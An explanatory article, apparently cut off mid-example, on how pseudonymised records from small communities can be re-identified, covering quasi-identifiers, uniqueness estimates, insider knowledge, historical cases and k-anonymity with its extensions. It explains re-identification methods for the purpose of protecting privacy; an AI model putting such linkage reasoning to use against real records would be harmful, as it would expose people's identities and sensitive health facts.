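# Re-identification risk when language models reason over pseudonymised records from small communities

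## What does a pseudonymised record still contain?

Pseudonymisation means replacing the names and other direct identifiers in a record with codes or placeholders and leaving the rest unchanged. Hospitals, researchers and courts do it so that other people can work with a file without seeing whose it is. Re-identification means linking a record without a name to the person it describes. It tends to be easiest where few people share the details left in the record, as in a village or among people with a rare disease. The subject has become more pressing because people now use language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to summarise and sort these records.

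Take an invented example. A clinic removes the name, address and patient number from a letter, and this remains:

> Patient A is a woman in her forties who lives on an island of 4,000 people. She has a condition that affects 1 person in 2,000. She teaches at the island's only secondary school. Her brother died in a ferry accident in 2019.

Someone who has lived on the island for a few years could probably put a name to her before reaching the end.

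### Sorting the details

A direct identifier is a detail that points to one person by itself. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) gives names, phone numbers and home addresses as examples. The clinic removed all of these. A quasi-identifier can identify someone only in combination with other details. The paper's examples include gender, occupation, place of work and date of birth. A sensitive fact is one that the person would not want others to learn, whether or not it helps anyone to find her.

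| Detail | Direct identifier | Quasi-identifier | Sensitive fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, patient number (removed) | Yes | | |
| Woman in her forties | | Yes | |
| Lives on the island | | Yes | |
| Teaches at the only secondary school | | Yes | |
| Has the rare condition | | Yes | Yes |
| Lost a brother in the 2019 ferry accident | | Yes | Often |

The diagnosis is both the fact that the clinic most wants to keep private and a strong clue to the patient's identity, since an island of 4,000 would have about two people with the condition. The clinic cannot simply delete it, because a medical letter without the diagnosis is not much use to a doctor or a researcher.

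The record also mentions her brother's death, which is a fact about somebody else. Everyone on the island knows about it, though they may not know that she is discussing it with a doctor. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU's member states, covers this case in its consultation draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the attributes that identify a person can be about other people, groups or objects linked to that person. A newspaper that reported the accident probably printed the brother's name, and she may well share his surname.

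A combination of details can single out one person even when many people share each detail. The EDPB gives the example of a street on a security camera where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. How much each detail contributes depends on context. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, notes in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that a family name may be enough to pick someone out at work but not in the general population. Similarly, "teaches at a secondary school" would narrow the search very little in London, but on the island it narrows it to the staff of one school.

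No fixed list of quasi-identifiers can hold everywhere. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide for the US standards agency NIST, says that "all information is potentially identifying information".

This problem is worse in free text than in a table, where the holder can count the columns. A letter may contain anything the doctor thought worth writing down, and nobody knows how many identifying details it holds until someone reads it or a program extracts them. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, conclude that the risk from matching combinations of details is measurable for structured data but not for free text. Their examples include a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, and one whose date of release from prison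 is recorded. They also describe a Scottish project that searched a year of discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals for similar contextual details. Some, such as a divorce or the ages of a patient's children, would not identify anyone on their own, but having several records from the same patient raised the risk. Members of the public in the project's workshops thought that children's ages were too much detail to share unless the research needed them.

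### Pseudonymised, de-identified, anonymised

People use "de-identification", "pseudonymisation" and "anonymisation" loosely and sometimes interchangeably. Garfinkel and colleagues use de-identification as the broad term for any process that removes the association between identifying data and a person. Pseudonymisation is one type of de-identification, in which the holder replaces the identity with a code, usually so that staff can match several observations of one patient over time, or trace a record back to the patient if there is a good reason to. Anonymisation is a process that nobody can reverse.

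Tracing a pseudonymised record back to a person normally involves what the EDPB (2025), in a plain-language summary, calls extra information, such as a lookup table or a secret key. Suppose the clinic keeps a list that matches "Patient A" to her real name. While the list exists, her letter is plainly pseudonymised. If the clinic shreds the list, some people would call the letter anonymised because the link has gone.

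Garfinkel and colleagues think this use of the word "anonymisation" is misleading, and they seem clearly right. Their example is a medical dataset with names, patient numbers, room numbers, times and test results. The hospital deletes the names and patient numbers, but anyone with a second list showing who was in which room at what time can restore the names without a key. Because the hospital cannot know whether such a list exists, Garfinkel and colleagues recommend avoiding the word altogether. European regulators still use it but set a strict standard for it. *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), from the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, states that "pseudonymisation is not a method of anonymisation" and treats it only as a useful security measure that makes a dataset harder to link to someone's identity.

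Readers who go to the sources should expect the terms to shift. Ford and colleagues treat de-identification and pseudonymisation as legal synonyms in the UK and the EU. The *De-Identification Handbook* describes another clash: the EDPB's 2025 guidelines stretch pseudonymisation to include changes to quasi-identifiers, such as giving an age range in place of an age, while the NIST guide uses a narrower sense. The narrower sense fits Patient A. The clinic swapped her name for a label and left everything else as it was. (What the law makes of the result is a separate question.)

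### The key is only one way back

Ford and colleagues describe three ways to trace a de-identified health record to a patient, only one of which involves the code.

A pseudonymised record may still contain identifiers that the software or the clerk missed, such as a first name halfway down a letter. Ford and colleagues consider this a small danger in most cases, since many people in a country share a name like "James". That reasoning depends on a large population. If the letter also says that the person "teaches at the island's only secondary school", the first name identifies them nearly as well as a full name would.

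An attacker can also try to reverse the pseudonyms, for instance by working out how a hospital generated them from its patient numbers. Whether this works depends on how strong the hospital's scheme is, and the attacker may also need some examples of pseudonyms matched to their true numbers. A label like "Patient A" can't be reversed this way because it isn't derived from a patient number.

The remaining route to re-identification, which matters most for small communities, is through the details in the record. A reader takes a distinctive event or combination of facts and looks for the person it fits. Ford and colleagues point out that this works for only one individual at a time. That is reassuring for the custodian of a million records, but not for Patient A, who can still be identified by a single search.

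The reader needs auxiliary information for this, meaning anything outside the record that helps to identify its subject. For Patient A it might be the staff page on the school's website, a newspaper report of the accident, or a neighbour's memory. The ICO asks organisations to consider the specific knowledge of doctors, relatives, friends and colleagues, and the EDPB draft has a similar list that adds neighbours. These people will often have little access to the record, but they already have auxiliary information about its subject. The clinic can keep its key secure, but it cannot control the newspaper's archive or list everything that people on the island remember.

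The ICO illustrates the use of auxiliary information with an example from outside medicine. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings by 500,000 subscribers, and it considered the data anonymised. Researchers used public ratings from the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users, and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

Garfinkel and colleagues warn that pseudonyms frequently raise the risk of re-identification by means other than the key. They do not explain why, but one reason is that if every letter about the same woman carries the same label, a reader can combine the letters and learn a few more details from each.

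### Naming, linking and learning

"Could someone identify her?" runs together three outcomes that are worth keeping apart, because a protection against one may do nothing about another.

In ordinary re-identification, a stranger reads the letter, finds the staff page and the newspaper report, and works out Patient A's real name.

A record can be unique without revealing whose it is. The ICO gives the example of a table of six Covid-19 patients from south London, only one of whom is in their twenties. That row does not identify the patient by itself, but a news story about a young patient might be enough to do so if the table dates from the first week of admissions, when young patients were rare. The ICO also warns that harm does not always require a name, since an organisation can act on a person it has singled out without learning who they are.

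**Linking two records of the same unnamed person.** Suppose a tribunal publishes a ruling on compensation for the ferry accident. It refers to "Claimant 7", a teacher in her forties who lost her brother, and sets out her earnings and a psychiatrist's evidence. A reader who compares the ruling with the clinic's letter can be fairly sure that Claimant 7 is Patient A. The reader still has no name, but now has a much fuller description, with more details to search for. The ICO calls this the mosaic or jigsaw effect. In its draft, the EDPB asks data holders to test the joined record again, because records that looked safe separately may not be safe together.

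A pseudonymised record can reveal a new fact about someone the reader already knows. Suppose a colleague of Patient A sees the letter. The colleague already knows who teaches at the school and whose brother died, so they recognise the patient without searching and learn the diagnosis. In a place where most people know each other, this is probably the outcome to worry about most, and it is easy to overlook if one pictures the threat as a stranger with a computer.

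A record can reveal a new fact without stating it. A letter that leaves out the diagnosis may still reveal it by mentioning a particular drug and a monthly flight to a specialist unit. Working out an unstated fact about a person from other details is called attribute inference. Statisticians have older names for much the same ideas. Garfinkel and colleagues quote a definition that separates identity disclosure, attribute disclosure and inferential disclosure. Inferential disclosure means that the data let someone estimate a fact about a person more accurately than they otherwise could.

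Some such conclusions do not depend on the person's record. If a national study finds that most people with the condition stop working before they are sixty, an islander who knows that Patient A has it may draw a conclusion about her career, but could have done so even if Patient A had never been in the study. The EDPB draft's test is to produce the data twice, once with the person's record and once without it, and compare how well the inference works. An inference that works equally well both times comes from knowledge about people in general, while one that works only when her record is included comes from that record.

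### Who holds such records, and what they want from a model

Hospitals and clinics are the best-documented case. Much of what doctors know about patients is in letters and notes, and some fields, such as mental health, have little structured data to use instead. According to Ford and colleagues, most researchers who ask for clinical text want software to turn it into columns for statistical analysis, and have no wish to read it themselves. Building that software still requires annotators to read a sample of the text and mark the relevant words and phrases. Language models have reduced the size of the sample, but developers still need real text to check the results. The benefits are considerable. One platform, at a mental health trust serving about 1.3 million people in south London, has supported more than 300 published papers. Ford and colleagues also cite a patient representative who called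 the current neglect of free text an "atrocious waste".

Courts hold a different sort of record, long and full of dated events. Charpentier and Lison work with 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators marked the identifying details by hand. A lawyer might want a model to summarise a few hundred such rulings or find the ones that resemble a client's case. A social worker taking over a family's file might want a timeline of the events in it. A school might want help drafting a support plan for a pupil. The school that employs Patient A might want help understanding an occupational health report about her.

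Few people who use these records want a patient's name, but most of the details they do want can also identify the patient. For example, a summary of a letter about why Patient A has stopped sleeping would be poor if it left out her brother's death.

The risk depends as much on where people work with the record as on their motives. Ford and colleagues argue that the risk from de-identified clinical text is very low in a secure data environment, where approved researchers work inside the custodian's own system and cannot bring in other datasets without permission. The argument is reasonable, but it relies largely on keeping the record away from auxiliary information. A search-enabled agent, a language model that can search the web, read the results and decide what to look up next, brings the two together. If a social worker pastes Patient A's letter into one, it could find the school's staff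 page and the newspaper's report of the accident in a few searches. The EDPB expects agentic AI to cut the time and cost of re-identification techniques, and thinks AI may also make it quicker to gather public information from many sources.

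## How few details single someone out in a small community?

A rare diagnosis, a sex and an approximate age are usually enough to single out one person on an island of 4,000 people, but the same details would fit more than a hundred people in a large city.

Suppose that N people live in the area and that a share p of people fit the description of Patient A. On average, λ = (N − 1)p of the other residents will fit it too. Each of them does not fit it with probability 1 − p, so the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^(N−1), which is very close to e^(−λ) when p is small. In that case Patient A is population unique, meaning that nobody else in the population shares her combination of details.

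Her condition affects 1 person in 2,000. About half of all people are female and roughly one in eight is in their forties, so p is about 1/2,000 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/32,000. On the island, λ is therefore about 0.125, and e^(−0.125) is about 0.88.

A reader who finds several matches may guess. If they pick at random among the people who fit, they will be right with probability about (1 − e^(−λ))/λ.

| Where she lives | What the reader knows | Others who fit (λ) | Chance that she is the only match | Chance that a random pick is right |
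|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island of 4,000 | Diagnosis, sex, decade of age | 0.125 | 88% | 94% |
| City of 4 million | Diagnosis, sex, decade of age | 125 | Practically zero | 0.8% |
| City of 4 million | The same, plus a job held by 1 person in 100 | 1.25 | 29% | 57% |

In the city, learning her job does as much for the reader as learning that she lives in one particular town of 40,000.

A detail that half the population shares halves the list of candidates. It takes about 12 halvings to get from the island's 4,000 people to one, and about 22 from the city's 4 million, only ten more for a population a thousand times larger. Patient A's sex counts as one halving, her decade of age as three, and her diagnosis as eleven. On the island, the diagnosis alone therefore leaves about two candidates.

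The reader may be able to identify the person without the diagnosis. If the island's school employs five women in their forties, probably only one of them lost a brother in a ferry accident.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the shares together assumes that the details are independent, which they often aren't. Adding "woman" to "midwife" narrows the search very little, whereas adding "man" might identify someone in a whole county. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, warns that nobody can generally predict how rare a combination is from how common each part of it is. In one of the paper's illustrations, a table of twelve patients, six are white and five are women, so one might expect two or three white women, but there is only one. An ordinary detail can also be rare in a particular place. Sweeney found that one Chicago postcode, which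 consisted mainly of a retirement community, had fewer than 12 residents under 65, and that the town of Hampshire, Illinois, had two Black women.

The formula is also valid only if residents' details are independent of one another, which isn't true of hereditary disease in families. Suppose Patient A has a hereditary condition and one sister on the island, also in her forties, who has an even chance of having it. The chance that Patient A is the only match then falls from 0.88 to about 0.44. This gives little protection, because a reader who can't tell which sister the letter describes has still found the family.

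Diseases cluster in places too. If a founding family brought the condition to the island and 1 islander in 200 now has it, λ rises to 1.25 and Patient A is unique with probability 0.29. But a national rate that includes such a cluster is too high for everywhere else, so a patient in an ordinary mainland village would be more exposed than that rate implies.

So the formula is best for estimating orders of magnitude. A custodian can rely on it to distinguish 0.1 other matches from 100, but shouldn't release a letter just because the estimate is 3 rather than 1.

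### How many Americans are unique?

Sweeney, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how few details single someone out because many US states were collecting hospital records and passing on copies. The copies gave each patient's five-digit ZIP code (the American postcode), date of birth and sex. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars, and it gave the same details next to each voter's name. Anyone with both could match names to patients, provided that the combination of details was usually unique to one person.

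Using summary tables from the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million, probably had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The figure fell to 53% when the ZIP code was replaced with the town, and to 18% when it was replaced with the county.

The 87% figure, which people still quote, is probably too high. Sweeney split the residents of each ZIP code into age groups and compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. A ten-year age group has 2 × 365 × 10 = 7,300 combinations, so Sweeney counted everyone in such a group as likely to be unique if it had 7,300 residents or fewer, and no one if it had more. But when 7,300 people are spread at random over 7,300 combinations, an average of one person per combination, only about 37% of them have a combination to themselves.

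Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise with a better method. Golle took the number of males and females of each age in every ZIP code area from the 2000 census, assumed that births fall evenly across the year, and estimated how many people would be the only one in their area with their sex and date of birth. The estimate was 63% for 2000 and 61% for 1990. Golle could not definitively explain why Sweeney's figure was different, but suspected the way the 1990 census tabulated ZIP codes. Sweeney's counting rule seems a more likely cause. For an average ZIP code of 25,000 people and 56,940 combinations of birth date and sex, Cook calculates in a blog post that about 64% of people would be unique, whereas Sweeney's rule would count all 25,000 as unique if their ages were evenly spread.

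Golle's more useful finding for anyone preparing a record is that a less precise birth date makes far fewer people unique. Replacing the full date of birth with the month and year cuts the share of people who are unique within their ZIP code from 63% to 4%. Giving only the year cuts it to 0.2%, and nine in ten people under fifty are then in a group of 40 or more with the same details.

The island has about a sixth as many people as that average ZIP code. A full date of birth and a sex would single out around 93% of its residents. With only the year of birth and a sex, a typical islander would match about 25 others, but adding a job or an illness to the record could still single them out.

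People who are not unique may still have little cover. When Golle used counties, only 15% of people were unique on sex and full date of birth, but 44% were in a group of five or fewer. (Requiring a minimum group size is the idea behind k-anonymity, which has its own section.)

### "It could be somebody else's record"

A custodian who releases only some of its records can argue that a person who is unique in the release may not be unique in the community. Suppose the clinic shares a tenth of its letters, and just one describes a woman in her forties with the condition. Another such woman might live on the island, and the clinic might have kept her letter back. El Emam, Jabbouri and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information*, call a person sample unique if nobody else in the released data has the same quasi-identifiers. Anyone in the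 sample who is population unique must be sample unique, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Withholding some letters protects patients well in the city, where a letter that is unique in the sample could belong to any of about 126 people, but it hardly helps on the island. λ depends on the island's population, not on how many letters the clinic releases, so Patient A is the only match with probability 0.88 whether the clinic shares all of its letters or one in ten. Withholding letters makes hers less likely to be released, but if it is released, a reader who finds it has little reason to doubt the match.

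Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, tested the defence on real populations. In their example, an employer finds a single record matching an employee in a published 1% sample of an insurer's customers, and the insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers it left out. To find out how often such a reply would be right, they built a statistical model that estimates from the sample how common each value is and how the values are correlated. They use the model to estimate p for a particular person, then apply the formula (1 − p)^(N−1) to the full population. Including the correlations avoids the crude multiplication used above for Patient A.

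The model was tested on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data, ranging from about 7,000 to 9 million people. Even when it was fitted to only 1% of the records, its estimate of the share of unique people was off by about four percentage points on average. Among individuals with an estimated probability of being unique above 95%, roughly 1 in 15 was not. An attacker who finds a match can therefore also estimate how likely it is to be correct.

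Rocher and colleagues' best-known example is William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts whose medical records Sweeney identified in 1997 from his ZIP code, birth date and sex. They put the chance that Weld was unique at 58%, and the chance that Sweeney had the right man at 77%. The second figure would have been 99.8% if the records had also shown that he had five children. They also calculated that 15 demographic details would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique, a figure the paper's abstract applies to all Americans.

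A later paper by the same team, *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025), is more relevant to small communities because it models how accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows. In one illustration, a method correctly identifies 99% of people among 100 candidates and 80% among 1,000, and the model predicts only 21% among 10,000. The paper gives writing style as an example of a clue that has not scaled to large populations. But a technique that looks harmless in a national test might work quite well once the reader knows which island the records come from.

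### Unique, but can anyone find her?

A unique record doesn't by itself reveal who the person is. El Emam, Jabbouri and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is the only one in a province born on 1 January 1950. Nobody could find that doctor by asking around, but anyone with a register of doctors and their birth dates could do so immediately. A reader needs no register to identify someone from a record that contains "Ottawa" and "Mayor". In Ontario, the team couldn't build a list of names and quasi-identifiers for the whole population, but they could for doctors and lawyers, because their professional bodies publish members' names. Belonging to a small, well-documented group makes a person easier to find, even in a large province.

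Patients with rare diseases often publish details that could link their names to pseudonymised records. Gow, Moffatt and Blackport (2020), in *Participation in patient support forums*, gathered information about 80 Americans with eight rare diseases, starting with patients' stories on public websites and Facebook support groups, then searching fundraising pages, social media, obituaries and a telephone directory. They estimated how many people in the United States would share each patient's sex, age group, marital status, disease and first three ZIP code digits, details that health datasets often keep after de-identification.

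Before Gow and colleagues added marital status and the disease, every patient was in a group of at least five. Afterwards, 74% were in groups of fewer than five, and 57.5% were in groups with an expected size below one. They describe each of these last patients as likely to be the only such person in the country. This slightly overstates how many are unique, as Sweeney's 87% does, because when the expected size is just below one, there is still a better than even chance that somebody else fits. However, they deliberately erred towards larger groups in their other estimates.

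For comparison, they ran the same analysis on ten people with multiple sclerosis, which has about a million cases in the United States. None of the ten was at high risk. The patients were about as easy to research, so the difference came from how common the disease is.

The team chose diseases with a high public profile, which probably made patients easier to find. For ethical reasons, they did not try to match anyone to a real health dataset, so the 74% is the share of these patients who would be exposed if their records were in one, not a rate of successful matches. The harm they have in mind is that a match would reveal things a patient hasn't chosen to share, such as the HIV diagnosis in the medical file of a man who writes publicly about his thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder.

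Gow and colleagues also estimate that knowing the date of a treatment would make a patient's group about 200 times smaller. Dates narrow the group so much because there are many possible dates. The date the public is most likely to know is the date of a death.

A national broadcaster in Canada obtained the government's database of suspected adverse drug reactions through an access-to-information request and matched the report of a 26-year-old woman's death to the public obituaries. It then contacted her family and used her case in a story about the drug. In *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports*, El Emam, Dankar and colleagues (2013) set out to measure how many other people in the database someone could identify in the same way.

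The team used official statistics on nearly two million deaths between 1997 and 2005 to build 1,000 simulated obituary registers, then matched the 3,482 deaths in the drug database against them. Their attacker, like the broadcaster, wants to be certain and so calls a family to check. If four obituaries fit a report and a call establishes whether the match is right nine times out of ten, one call confirms the right family with probability 0.9/4, or about 0.23. The team counted anything above 0.2 as high risk.

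| Details in the report | Reports at high risk after one call |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, exact date, province | 18% to 31% |
| Age, sex, exact date | 2% to 5% |
| Age, sex, month and year, province | Under 1% |

The ranges reflect different assumptions about how often a family would confirm or deny the match. The simulated registers would push the figures up because they list every death, which real obituary pages don't. But a real obituary may also mention the illness, the town and the surviving relatives, which the simulation didn't use.

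Removing the day from the date reduced the risk more than removing the province did, and the team recommends it, partly because of the effort an attacker would still need. An attacker willing to ring every matching family would nearly always put the record at high risk, but the team thinks the number of calls would deter most people. In a town with two deaths that month, an attacker would have at most two families to ring, so the number of calls would not deter most people.

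### The insider

Unlike everyone described so far, an insider (a reader who already knows the community) does not need a list such as a voter roll, a Facebook page or a set of obituaries to identify someone.

An insider starts with fewer candidates, perhaps a few hundred acquaintances. They can also match on details that no register contains, like a limp, a feud over a boundary wall or a favourite expression. They may even know that the person is in the file because they drove her to the appointment, in which case releasing only a tenth of the clinic's letters does not protect her. None of the percentages above covers insiders, because Sweeney and Golle counted people who share a birth date, and nobody has collected comparable data on what neighbours know.

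Researchers who interview people have worried for decades about deductive disclosure, in which a reader works out who a participant is from the traits and circumstances in the published account. Online Ethics Center's *Author's Commentary on "Keeping Things Private"* gives an example from the research-ethics writer Joan Sieber: if a study of teachers names the school district, someone who knows the district can probably recognise individual teachers by their age, sex and years of service. A researcher might well put such ordinary details in a table without considering the risk.

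Some research teams have concluded that de-identification cannot protect their participants. *Counseling at all contacts for postpartum contraceptive use* is an interview study in a small area of Ethiopia with few health facilities. The investigators did not release the transcripts publicly because they did not believe that any amount of de-identification would stop local people from working out who had spoken. Outside researchers must ask for access and sign an agreement.

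*Expatriate Nurses' Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation*, a study of foreign nurses in Saudi hospitals, gives its 17 participants codes but never attaches a nationality, hospital, speciality and length of service to any one code. Readers learn how many nurses came from each country and what P7 said, but not which country P7 came from. A clinical letter can't easily keep such details apart, because its purpose is to describe one patient.

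### Two disguised towns

In 1958 the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman published *Small Town in Mass Society*, a study of Candor, New York, which they called Springdale. According to University of Illinois Press, they drew on extensive interviews to show how large outside institutions were reshaping small-town life. *Academic Bureaucrats and Sensitive Townspeople*, a Contingent Magazine article by a writer who grew up in Candor, describes a review published in a nearby newspaper in January 1958. The reviewer complained that the book treated gossip as fact and that anyone who knew the town could readily identify the individuals in it.

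Changing the town's name could not have prevented this. A central argument of the book was that one man and his circle controlled the town. In a town that size, "the man who runs everything" identifies one person, much as "Mayor" and "Ottawa" do together. Vidich and Bensman could hardly have blurred the description without dropping the argument, just as the clinic can't delete the diagnosis from a medical letter.

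The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes had a similar experience with *Saints, Scholars and Schizophrenics* (1979), her book about mental illness in a village in the west of Ireland that she called Ballybran. She also gave the villagers pseudonyms. A review in *Metapsychology* calls this strategy a complete failure because the villagers recognised one another instantly on reading the book, and persistent outsiders eventually worked out which village it was. Scheper-Hughes herself later printed the village's Irish name, An Clochan, in the *Preface to the 2000 Edition*.

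In *Ire in Ireland*, Scheper-Hughes (2000) recounts that the Irish press attacked the book as a violation of the community's privacy, and that her return visit in the summer of 1999 ended with her expulsion from the village.

We can't estimate how often disguises fail from these two notorious cases, because books about towns where nobody objected are unlikely to attract articles forty years later. But the cases do show the order in which the protection broke down. The pseudonyms protected against strangers for a time, but in Ballybran they failed at once against the neighbours, whom the villagers had to go on living with.

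### When nobody is named and everyone is exposed

Part of the anger in Ballybran was about a claim that covered a whole group of villagers, and had little to do with identifying individuals. *The Good Thief* (2024), an essay on Scheper-Hughes's book and its reception, summarises one of the book's main claims as being that families kept their last-born sons at home, unmarried, to look after ageing parents, and in effect groomed them for madness. Every last-born son still living with his parents in the village fitted that description, so neighbours could apply the claim to a man who had never spoken to Scheper-Hughes.

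This shows a gap in the European regulators' test described earlier, which compares what a reader could infer with and without one person's record. The claim about last-born sons would probably stand if any one man's interview were removed, so under that test it counts as knowledge about people in general. But the claim covers only a few households, and everybody knows which ones they are.

A table can also reveal something about a person when readers can't tell which row is theirs. In an invented example from El Emam and colleagues' paper on drug reactions, all five men born in 1967 have had a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect a heart attack. A reader who knows that a male neighbour is in the table and was born in 1967 learns that he had the test. Adding more men born that year wouldn't protect him if they had all had the test too.

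Families are the smallest groups of this kind. The same paper points out that when a report reveals that someone died while taking a drug for a stigmatised infectious or hereditary disease, people may assume the relatives have the disease too. If Patient A's condition is hereditary, her letter also reveals that her sister, who may never have been to the clinic, could have it.

A suspicion can do harm even if it is wrong. Suppose a report says, without giving a name, that one of the maths teachers at the island's school is being treated for alcohol dependence. If the school has two maths teachers, a stranger has an even chance of picking the right one, which would make many data custodians uneasy. Other islanders may also come to think that the second teacher drinks, although he isn't in the clinic's files.

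## What does k-anonymity guarantee, and where does it stop?

A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 others. A clinic that wants to share a table of patients can achieve this by making the details less specific. *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (Samarati and Sweeney, 1998) introduced the idea to stop people from matching medical records to voter lists.

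Let Q be the set of columns whose values a reader might know from elsewhere. Rows with the same values in every column of Q form an equivalence class. The table is k-anonymous with respect to Q if every equivalence class has at least k rows.

In return, the clinic gets a limit on re-identification. A reader who knows someone's age, sex and village can find the right class but can't tell which row is theirs. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) gives the probability of picking the right row as at most 1/k.

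This holds only if each person has one row. If Patient A visited the clinic three times and the table has a row for every visit, her own three rows could form a class of three. Q must also include every column whose values the reader could know. Samarati and Sweeney concede that a data holder can't be sure of this, and point to policies, laws and contracts for dealing with the remaining risk.

### Twelve patients on an island

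Suppose the clinic wants to share this invented table with k = 3. The quasi-identifiers are age, sex and village. Norby and Tarn are in the north of the island, and Quay and Marsh are in the south. Patient A is the 44-year-old woman.

| Age | Sex | Village | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | F | Quay | Asthma |
| 44 | F | Quay | Rare condition |
| 47 | F | Marsh | Diabetes |
| 49 | F | Marsh | Asthma |
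| 51 | M | Norby | Depression |
| 55 | M | Tarn | Depression |
| 58 | M | Norby | Depression |
| 63 | F | Norby | Arthritis |
| 66 | F | Tarn | Diabetes |
| 71 | F | Norby | Arthritis |
| 78 | F | Tarn | Heart disease |
| 23 | M | Marsh | Epilepsy |

The clinic can generalise, which means replacing a value with a broader one, or suppress, which here means deleting a whole row.

| Step | Rows still in a class smaller than 3 | What researchers lose |
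|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | Nothing |
| Replace ages with decades | 12 | Exact ages |
| Replace villages with north or south | 5 | Any comparison between villages |
| Widen the decades to twenty-year bands | 1 | The difference between a patient of 42 and one of 58 |
| Delete the man of 23 | 0 | The only patient under 40 and the only case of epilepsy |

The clinic had to widen the age bands for everybody because of four women over 60. It could have kept ten-year bands by deleting those four women as well as the young man, but that would have removed five of the twelve patients from the data.

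Keeping the man of 23 would also have meant losing much of the table's detail. Nobody else is under 40, so the clinic would have needed forty-year age bands and would still have had to remove either everyone's sex or everyone's half of the island. Similarly, in Samarati and Sweeney's example of eleven patients with k = 2, keeping one widow meant coarsening nearly every column, whereas without her they only had to shorten the dates of birth to years. They prefer deleting rows, up to a limit that the data holder sets, because a deletion affects one row and a coarser column affects all of them. That is sensible for most statistics, but it removes the unusual patients, whom a researcher may most want to study.

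### When everyone in a class has the same diagnosis

The clinic can now release three classes.

| Class | Diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Women aged 40–59, south | Asthma, asthma, diabetes, rare condition |
| Men aged 40–59, north | Depression, depression, depression |
| Women aged 60–79, north | Arthritis, arthritis, diabetes, heart disease |

Suppose a neighbour knows that a 55-year-old man in Tarn is in the table. The neighbour can't tell which of the three rows is his, but all three list depression as the diagnosis, so the neighbour learns that he has depression. Similarly, all five men in El Emam and colleagues' example had the same blood test.

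If everyone in a class has the same diagnosis, anyone who can place a person in that class learns that person's diagnosis. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, call this a homogeneity attack. To estimate how common such classes are, they imagine a table of 60,000 people with three possible diagnoses, divided into classes of five. About one class in 81 would have a single diagnosis, which would expose 740 people. With classes of three, the same reasoning gives one class in nine. Real diagnoses tend to correlate with age and sex, which would usually make single-diagnosis classes more common.

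A class with several diagnoses may not protect its members either. Suppose a colleague of Patient A knows that two of the four women in her class carry inhalers and that another has diabetes. The remaining diagnosis, the rare condition, must then be Patient A's. A colleague who is herself one of the four can also rule out her own row.

To address this, Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity, which requires each class to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. The simplest version requires l different values. The clinic could reach l = 2 by restoring the 23-year-old man's record, using forty-year age bands and removing the location. The men's class would then contain three cases of depression and one of epilepsy. But a neighbour would still put the probability that the man in Tarn has depression at 75%, compared with 25% for a patient picked at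 random from the whole table.

In a starker example from Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 1% of the people in a dataset have a disease. A class in which half the members have it is as diverse as a class with two values can be, yet it raises a reader's estimate of the chance that each member has the disease from 1% to 50%. Counting different values also ignores how similar they are, so four nearly equal incomes can reveal more than three that are far apart.

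In *t-Closeness*, Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) proposed a stricter condition, that the mix of sensitive values in each class be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. If all diagnoses are treated as equally different from one another, the distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no diagnosis in common. The enlarged men's class is 0.67 from the whole table. The clinic could bring every class to 0 only by merging all twelve patients into one class, because a diagnosis that occurs once in the table can't be equally common in two classes.

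Even t-closeness with t = 0 fails if being in the table reveals the secret. If the clinic publishes a table of patients with Patient A's condition, anyone who learns that she is in it knows her diagnosis.

### Why small groups are the hard case

A table of twelve rows can be split into at most four classes when k is three, or two when k is five. Once k is above six, the only possible class is the whole table. A national register of 120,000 patients could have 24,000 classes of five, and researchers could still compare ages and regions in detail.

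For a rare disease, k-anonymity may be impossible to achieve on the island. About two of its 4,000 people have Patient A's condition, so a table that shows both the island and the diagnosis can't normally reach k = 3. If the table also gives sex and decade of age, it would have to cover an area of about 96,000 people before it could expect to include three women in her age group with the condition. That table could no longer name the island, so researchers couldn't use it to study the island specifically.

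k counts rows in the table and not people in the world. In a large population this makes it cautious. On the island, where the clinic treats almost everybody, being unique in the table is nearly the same as population uniqueness.

### Small numbers in published tables

The clinic could publish counts instead of rows. Publishers usually hide any count below a minimum cell size. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, quotes guidance from the US Department of Education that "statisticians consider a cell size of 3 to be the absolute minimum", with 5 or 10 as safer choices.

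Suppose the clinic has a minimum of 5 and wants to publish how many islanders it treated for depression last year.

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Men | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 23 | 13 | 36 |

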